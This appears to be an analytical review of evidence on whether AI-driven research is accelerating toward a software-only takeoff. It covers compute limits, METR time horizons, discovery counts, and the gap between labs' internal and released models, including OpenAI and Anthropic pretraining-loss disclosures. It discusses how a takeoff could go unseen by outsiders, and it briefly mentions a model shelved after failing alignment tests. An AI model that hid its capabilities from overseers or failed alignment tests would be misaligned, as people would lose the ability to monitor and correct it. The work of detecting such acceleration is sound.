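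The threshold assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold growth that includes improvements at every stage of development. Using that estimate and leaving the growth in research effort unchanged would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. The conclusion that the loop is not yet strong enough therefore depends on the same uncertain growth rate that most affects Tadepalli's results.

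The model also allows for short bursts of acceleration. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the whole run would become only twice as efficient. Acceleration may also be narrow. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, while its performance in the wider economy improves slowly. Anyone relying on productivity statistics to detect a takeoff would then miss its early stages.

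The AI Futures Project puts more emphasis on judgment. In its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI first takes over all of a company's coding. It then matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Finally, AI research continues without people until AI far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

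In this model, faster coding matters less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better research taste can still help because it yields more progress per experiment. In the fastest simulations, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of AI capabilities take less time than the last. This happens only if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. The simulated outcomes range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until the company gets more compute.

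One of the modellers put the chance of moving from automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30%, slightly above the simulations' 26%. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the closeness of the two figures adds little support. Taste in choosing experiments could still matter a great deal. Tadepalli's model leaves out the possibility that AI might have better taste than any human, and the elasticity formula treats a thousand mediocre researchers as equivalent to a smaller number of brilliant ones.

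### Getting more from the same chips

A company short of compute could run smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers might one day train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could use small experiments to answer many other questions and skip most of the large runs.

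Smaller experiments would raise the limit that compute places on research, but might not remove it. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can always learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that number still stops growing when their compute does. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs. More efficient training may not help either if the company uses the compute it saves to build larger models, because the experiments that matter would grow with them.

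Choosing and running experiments more carefully could also save compute. AI systems doing research could look for bugs before a run begins, stop it as soon as the answer is clear and compare the result with every earlier experiment. Human researchers already do all of this, but they have less time for it. The company could also put more effort into work that needs little model training, such as writing better instructions for existing models or connecting them to new tools.

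Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If that relationship held at every scale, compute would have a weight of only about 0.2, compared with the two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill infer from spending. A weight of 0.2 would reduce r by about a fifth, close to Forethought's reduction of a quarter. But the researchers were guessing about a much milder shortage of compute than a workforce of millions would face.

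Even if these methods work, progress would probably be slower than with abundant compute, because a company would use them mainly when it lacked the compute for the experiments it preferred. Forethought first put r at about 1 to 4, then lowered its range to about 0.5 to 2 to account for this problem at a company with no new hardware.

Training time is a separate obstacle, but the company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. After a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software-only takeoff but not prevent it.

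The company could also move chips from customers to research. If it started with an even split, moving all the customer chips would double its research compute. In the elasticity formula, this doubles the ceiling, from 2 to 4 times today's output at an elasticity of 0.5, or from 32 to 64 times at 0.83. The company could do this only once and would lose its income from customers.

### When the shortage would show

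How soon a software loop would become visible depends on how much compute it needs. Suppose a company splits its chips evenly between customers and research, and wants ten times as much research output. The table shows the minimum extra compute the company would need, even with unlimited AI labor.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research compute needed | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 times | Cut off all customers and still add 1.5 times its entire stock of chips |
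| 0.67 | 2.5 times | Cut off all customers and still add a quarter of its stock |
| 0.75 | 1.25 times | Move a quarter of its customers' chips to research |
| 0.83 or more | No extra | Nothing that customers or suppliers would notice |

These are minimum figures, because the AI researchers need chips to run on. A company could get some of those chips by reallocating chips within its research department. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, a change its customers would not have noticed.

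At a low elasticity, a company could not keep the loop going this way for long. It would have to buy or rent chips, or give its customers slower service and tighter limits. It might sell access to its better models to pay for more hardware, but that would show the public what the models could do. None of these signs would be conclusive, since AI companies already buy as many chips as they can and ration popular products for ordinary commercial reasons. Those reasons would be less likely to explain a sudden effort to get chips while a company was turning away paying customers.

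At a high elasticity, the company could speed up research without buying new chips or diverting the ones that serve its customers, at least until software approached its limits. It could keep serving its old models as usual while AI researchers improved the next ones. Research would also accelerate most in this case, so outsiders who relied on chip purchases and service quality would get the least warning of the fastest takeoff.

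## What signs of faster software progress reach the public?

If a company could speed up its research without new chips, outsiders would have to judge its progress by what its software can do. They can test the models it sells and count the discoveries people make with them. They can also watch prices, revenue and scientific papers for effects of AI on the wider economy. Most of these signs appear only after somebody chooses to release a model or publish a result.

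### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known public measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models reached 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

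METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the basic method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

- Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. A 27-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and agents usually work several times faster than people. A model with that horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for three days, because the people METR pays are new to each task, while most real jobs depend on knowing the project and the colleagues.

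The November update added much longer tasks and some that a computer can't score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of these open-ended tasks. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A software-only takeoff would need AI that can choose promising research directions, and the public measure is weakest on open-ended skills like this.

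Outsiders can trust the pace of improvement in METR's time horizons more than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR (2026) had estimated in March that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%.

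Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that crossed such a range would appear to improve suddenly even if research had not sped up.

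AI progress is getting harder to measure because the test tasks are becoming too easy for the models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It released longer tasks more than six months later, and at the current pace horizons more than triple in that time. Replacing old tasks is also expensive because two people each attempting 50 new 32-hour tasks would need 3,200 hours of skilled work in total.

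Suppose progress became twice as fast, so that horizons doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6. If the intervals were as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, it would take about nine months for the latest horizon to be clearly above the old trend, at 5.5 times the trend's level. Horizons would have grown 30-fold by then. The change would be clear sooner with results from several models or with narrower intervals.

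The measure could also raise a false alarm. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from tests with those OpenAI and Google reported for real internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived them from a broader index of test scores rather than METR's direct measurements, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. But he also found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. If it keeps widening, the public measure will exaggerate how fast AI is getting better at real research.

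### Has progress already accelerated?

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but in a takeoff the doublings would come faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this acceleration using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

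They fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. To avoid favoring a curve just because it matched the past, they fitted each one to the data up to a certain date and checked how well it predicted the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. They also left out individual observations, or blocks of days, to see whether a different curve would perform best.

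Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

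The reasoning models that appeared in 2024 could explain this result without a takeoff, since a single new approach to training could produce a jump followed by a steeper line. A feedback loop might look more like a hyperbola, but several of the accelerating curves fitted almost equally well, so the test doesn't show which explanation is right. The result also came more than a year after the change it detected. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to improve.

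Test scores also reflect both better software and more compute, and the public seldom knows how much compute went into a model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a review from spring 2026, Todd discusses Claude Mythos Preview, which made about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index but appeared to be on trend on Epoch's. AI might have sped up Anthropic's research, or the company might simply have trained a much larger model, which would help explain why Mythos cost about five times as much to use. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or an unusually large increase in compute, but could not rule out a feedback loop.

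### Are people making discoveries faster?

Discoveries provide a check that doesn't depend on an evaluator's choice of tasks. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR's staff checked the work but expected some mistakes to remain.

The sharpest change was in cybersecurity, where people reported far more vulnerabilities, or security flaws, than in 2025.

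| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026, up to the date shown | Linked to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 26 |

These counts partly reflect how hard people are looking. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and other companies had similar programs. The number of the most severe flaws grew less than the rest. One database recorded 45% more known vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. However, attackers often don't exploit a vulnerability until months or years later.

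In mathematics, METR counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI in 2026, too few to establish a rate. A longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős showed a clearer increase, but METR could date many of those solutions only roughly. The count of three was out of date three months later, when Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. That problem is on three of METR's lists.

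METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the closest of the three fields to the software loop. It examined seven series, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, which has risen by about 50 rating points a year since 2013. METR found the lack of clear acceleration somewhat puzzling, since AI had already set records on individual optimization problems.

Secrecy could explain part of the difference. People who find a security flaw usually report it so that somebody can fix it, and mathematicians publish proofs to get credit. But an AI company that finds a better training method has good reason to keep it from competitors. Companies do announce some gains. Google DeepMind said its AlphaEvolve system had shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1%, and OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make its models generate text over 15% more efficiently. However, outsiders can't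 calculate a rate of discovery from the examples companies choose to publish.

### What the NanoGPT speedrun shows

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used to test AI agents in July, is also a rare public record of progress in training language models. All contestants must reach the same standard on eight H100 chips, so nearly all the improvement comes from software.

METR (2026) classified the 77 speedrun records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for a factor of 3, and new ideas from the contest for a factor of only 1.6. The speedrun therefore mostly shows how quickly people apply methods that others have already published. Ideas can also spread from the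 contest to large models. Two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, were trained with Muon, a method that first appeared in the contest.

Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent together with a human. One agent noticed that the training code was ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. None of the four contributions involved a deep new idea, but they looked much like the typical human contributions of the time. METR could not tell how much guidance the agents received, how much compute they used or how often they failed. People may also have used AI without saying so.

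METR later estimated the human effort behind the records, which by then numbered 82. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate, which is highly uncertain, was about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup. At that rate, the 33-fold improvement took about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of work for one person. A company with thousands of AI researchers could put in that many hours in a day, though it would still have to wait for experiments.

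AI agents do better when somebody pays for many attempts. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. They did about 10,000 runs, and the better agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. In Prime Intellect's later test on a related track, Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. METR's count of official records did not yet include these results. Outsiders can learn even less from the contest about progress inside AI companies, which don't have to enter their best methods.

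### The release gap

Public tests can cover only models that outsiders can use. METR sometimes tests a model before its release, but publishes a time horizon only once the model is public. Testing typically takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some models. This creates a release gap, the difference between what companies' internal models can do and what the public can measure.

The public sometimes learns of internal models through their discoveries. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method for 3-SAT, a central problem in the theory of computing, on October 16, 2026, with no human input. OpenAI released a similar result ten days later, and Anthropic published its own by the end of October. The public learned of the discovery within about two weeks but could not test the model that made it.

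A few outsiders may get to use an internal model. The startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove a long-open conjecture in quantum computing, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

A model may also never come out. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A chart of public models would therefore omit 6.1, and any progress it represented would appear later as part of the step to 6.2. The stricter safety requirements that OpenAI has said are slowing its releases protect users, but they also widen the release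 gap.

Leaving out unreleased models can change what a trend looks like. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart with scores for several of these models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who saw only the public models could believe that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but that this account doesn't fit once the internal models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in several ways and reads it more cautiously, thinking that a jump with Mythos followed by a moderately faster trend fits quite well. Dprkay also found that two internal models scored within 1.7 points of public models with the same dates, a difference of about three weeks of progress. The gap between internal and public models may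 therefore be small at times, though two cases aren't enough to tell how large it gets.

Outsiders with access to the same model as an AI company still can't do as much with it. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's informal estimate that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. Companies can also restrict the public version. Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with developing leading language models, and at first didn't tell users when the limits applied. A public test of a model's ability to do AI research could therefore underestimate what the model can do inside the company.

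### Would competition close the gap?

Competition gives companies a reason to release models, because customers can switch to a rival with a better one. It can also lead companies to announce discoveries sooner, since one that waits may lose the credit. But competition makes companies more secretive about their methods. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers.

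A company also faces less pressure to release its best models as it gets further ahead, because it can keep its customers with a model only slightly better than its competitors' best. If its internal research took off, it could release modest improvements and keep the stronger models for research. The gap between its internal and public models could then be widest during a takeoff, when the public would most need to know about it.

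If the leading company stopped releasing models while its rivals continued at the current pace, the time horizons of public models would still grow tenfold in a year. The chart would look normal once the rivals had caught up with the leader's last release. In the same year, the time horizons of the leader's unreleased models would grow a hundredfold if they doubled every 1.8 months.

People would notice if a company stopped releasing models, but they could explain it in several ways. The company might have run into technical trouble, failed its own safety tests or decided that its chips were worth more for research. It would probably lose customers, and investors would ask why. A company that kept selling slightly improved models would attract much less attention.

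### One company or many firms?

Automation would leave more traces if it spread across many firms, as in Drexler's picture of research divided among many AI services. Firms that used AI successfully would sell new products, cut prices or publish more. They would also compete for the same chips, and outsiders could compare their results. Cybersecurity already looks somewhat like this, because many people use models they can buy to search for software flaws, and public databases list the flaws they find.

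Revenue is one sign of widespread use. Todd regards it as the hardest measure to game, because customers have to be willing to pay. Excluding Google's Gemini, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Some of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic was growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold.

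Quarterly figures are even less steady. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. Sustained for a year, the first rate would multiply revenue by 35 and the second by less than 5. Revenue growth can drop this much without a slowdown in AI research, because a company can run short of chips to serve its customers or have fewer new customers left to win.

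Compute rental prices might react sooner. If AI workers became as useful as human ones, firms would bid up the price of the chips that run them. Todd put the rent of an H100 at around $2 an hour and thought it could in principle rise toward a typical American office wage of about $50 an hour. Rents had been falling by about 30% a year as chips improved, but rose by 30% in the four months before his review. Popular coding tools could have caused that increase without any takeoff. And a company that ran automated research on chips it already controlled would not need to bid for more, so rents might hardly move.

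Counts of scientific papers are easy to collect but hard to interpret. METR found that monthly submissions in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, had risen from an average of 368 in 2025 to 743 in July 2026. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in theorems, figures or tables per paper. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more co-authors. In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv began to limit each author to two submissions a month, but the total reached a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit will make later counts harder to compare with earlier ones.

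Even a real surge in papers would be weak evidence about research inside one AI company. Its staff could stop publishing their best methods, and the monthly total of more than 40,000 papers would barely change.

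## What have the labs' internal records shown?

AI companies measure their own progress in ways outsiders rarely see. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed one of these measurements, the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The figures showed that progress on this measure had sped up sharply about nine months before he published them. Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that they would help competitors judge where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

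### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text and code, which produces a base model. In reinforcement learning, the model then practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen, so reinforcement learning does not affect this measure.

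Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in the test text and average the results:

- Loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

Another name for this number is log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

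OpenAI tested all its models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosures, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had 0.761. An unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732 the same month. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, 47% and 48%, respectively. The gains look small partly because the average includes many tokens that any good model can guess.

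### The break in February 2026

Two days after the disclosure, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published METR's analysis of the 13 models in OpenAI's record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The drop of about 0.12 in the nine months after February would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

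The sevenfold figure depends on how the lines are drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times. Even the low end is surprising, because standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, with each tenfold increase in training compute lowering the loss by less than the one before.

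Some of the contrast comes from how little the loss fell earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came almost three years apart. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and unless OpenAI corrected for this, the early line looks flatter than it should. That would exaggerate the ratio but couldn't by itself produce a break two years later.

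Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI itself describes the test sample as small. The sample also contains only code, so if OpenAI had put more or better code into its training data in 2026, its models would have improved faster on this sample than on other kinds of text.

### A feedback loop or a backlog?

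AI could have caused the break by speeding up OpenAI's research, as it would in a software loop, but Pachocki's post doesn't claim that it did. He writes that an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

The rival explanation, proposed by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI had a backlog of research and unused compute. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips, and that it could apply both together once it solved its pretraining problems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, internally named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which would leave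 room for at least one larger training run, since outsiders think the biggest runs take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

Ordinary human research can accumulate gains of this kind. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10^19 calculations, so the proportions may differ in a leading model. But a company that had fallen behind on data could catch up quickly without help from AI.

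OpenAI has not published the data that would best separate the two explanations:

- Training compute for each model. Raschka asks for the same chart with compute in place of dates. If the 2026 models follow the old relationship between compute and loss, larger training runs explain the break. If they do better than that, the cause is software or data.
- The date of each improvement. OpenAI could retrain a small model with and without each new method and note when its researchers found it. A backlog would consist mostly of ideas from 2024 and 2025.
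- The origin of each improvement. Human researchers can also find better software faster, so a company would have to record how much of the work AI did.
- Loss on other kinds of text, such as books or scientific papers, which would show whether the gain extends beyond code.

Future models will provide a slower test of whether the faster pace came from a backlog, because a backlog eventually runs out. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss would fall to about 0.74 by November 2027 at the old pace and 0.61 at the new one. OpenAI's unreleased model already has a loss below 0.74, so the fast period had not ended by November 2026. However, that model could still be part of the backlog.

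### Was the progress hidden?

OpenAI sold models that it trained after the break, so the progress itself was not secret, but the public couldn't measure the models' loss because the test text was private. The usual public measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, have no matching break in early 2026.

METR researchers proposed an explanation for this on December 5, in a note that received less review than METR's main research. As Techkoll summarises it, models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models got much better at this in 2024 and 2025, while their loss hardly changed. In 2026 the base models improved quickly instead. A general index could rise steadily throughout because one source of progress had replaced another.

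If this is right, OpenAI's record revealed a hidden change in where progress came from, which is less alarming than a hidden takeoff. The change would still matter to forecasters, because a company that improved both sources of progress quickly at once would advance faster than the index has so far. The indexes could also be missing gains from the better base models, either because their tests don't reward what those models can do or because companies need time to learn to use them.

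Construction data showed that OpenAI had the means for larger training runs, but not when it would use them. The company's total electrical capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and tripled again in 2025. The loss barely changed after the first increase and fell steeply after the second. Worldwide chip sales also showed no jump that would have pointed to February 2026.

Brockman's remark was the most specific public sign, and it came within weeks of the break. But company leaders often make big promises about their next model, and the remark contained no measurement. It became informative once OpenAI published the losses and gw could match it to a date on the chart.

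### Anthropic's unreleased models

Anthropic answered with its own figures on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by chief science officer Jared Kaplan, reports Anthropic's pretraining losses and scores on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The charts included three models that the company had not released. The table compares each with the strongest public Claude model of the same month, using figures that 机器之心 took from the charts.

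| Month in 2026 | Public model | Loss | Score | Unreleased model's loss | Unreleased model's score | Lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 0.238 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | 0.231 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 0.225 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

The lead in capability grew from 1.2 points to 6.9 in three months. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, 6.9 points is nearly three months of progress. The losses suggest a similar delay, since the unreleased August model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, the strongest public model when Anthropic published the charts. Three models are too few to establish that the release gap is widening, but they show that it can be much longer than the roughly three weeks in the two earlier cases.

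Leaving out the unreleased models also changes the trend. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Fable 5.2 in November, it fell at about the same rate. If the second period ends with the unreleased November model instead, the rate doubles to about 0.04 a year. These rates depend heavily on which models start and end each period. METR, looking at the whole curve, thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test texts, so nobody can compare their losses directly.

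Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far less. OpenAI made no similar disclosure. Kaplan concludes that better algorithms now drive most of the growth in capability, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run. The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. But an outsider who estimated a model's strength from the size of its training run would have underestimated Claude.

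### What METR could see and could not share

In its October 2026 assessment, METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, but it couldn't publish most of its best evidence, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust. According to dprkay, METR did say it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

That points to software, but not necessarily to software written by AI. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report, two mentioned hiring, and one of those two considered it the biggest factor. Another favored an explanation unrelated to AI, but the published version redacts it. Dprkay reads the chart as showing that progress ran about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has recently reached about twice the earlier pace.

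In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, as the public scores alone show. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

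Anthropic's loss record provides a partial test of this idea. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores but barely changed the loss. If Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, something besides reinforcement learning was also improving. The cause could have been better data, new hires or AI doing some of the research.

Evidence from inside the labs led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, all the authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

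Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head, made a simpler forecast earlier in 2026 that shows how such an estimate affects the date. He assumed that AI had doubled coding speed at leading companies, a gain of 1 (the speed-up minus one), and that this gain would double every five months. At a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Reaching that point would take about 21 months. If the current gain were only half as large, it would take five months longer. The growth rate matters more, and to measure it a company has to ask the same questions repeatedly.

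### More code or faster research?

Anthropic has also published figures on its staff's productivity. Compared with 2021 to 2024, contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per day into the company's software in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second. But code is only part of research, and Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research each person was doing.

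Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model:

- Research output per person = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result hardly depends on how well code and other work substitute for each other. If they are poor substitutes, researchers would shift time from coding to other work, so an eightfold increase in code would imply that AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If they are good substitutes, researchers would spend most of their day coding, and each hour of coding would be only about five times as productive. Output per person would be 2.75 times the old level in the first case and 2.91 times in the second.

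The quality of the code matters more. In an earlier METR trial, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Correcting for a factor of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and output per person to between 1.8 and 2.1 times the old level. Researchers may also write programs they would not have bothered with before, or code more because it has become fun. Kwa estimates about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

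METR's *Notes* warned in March 2026 that the maintainers of several software projects would have rejected roughly half the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Anthropic counts only code that it has merged. Review before merging filters out some bad work, but it will catch less if busy staff check less carefully.

More research per person still isn't the same as faster AI progress, because experiments need compute. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which human and AI labor has a weight of 0.55 and compute has the rest:

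- Speed-up of research = (output per person)^0.55

If each person produced 2.5 times as much as before, research would run about 1.7 times as fast. It would run about 1.4 times as fast if labor had a weight of only a third, as Ho and Whitfill infer from company spending. An eightfold increase in code may therefore mean that a company makes in a year the progress that once took 17 to 20 months. This estimate fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress.

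The staff's survey answers are harder to reconcile with the other records. In March 2026, Anthropic employees using Mythos Preview reported a median fourfold increase in their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal reading, on which the company would do as well without AI if every technical employee worked four times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold increase would make research about 2.1 times as fast, which contradicts Anthropic's statement. Either the staff overestimated the increase, or labor contributes less to research speed than the formula assumes.

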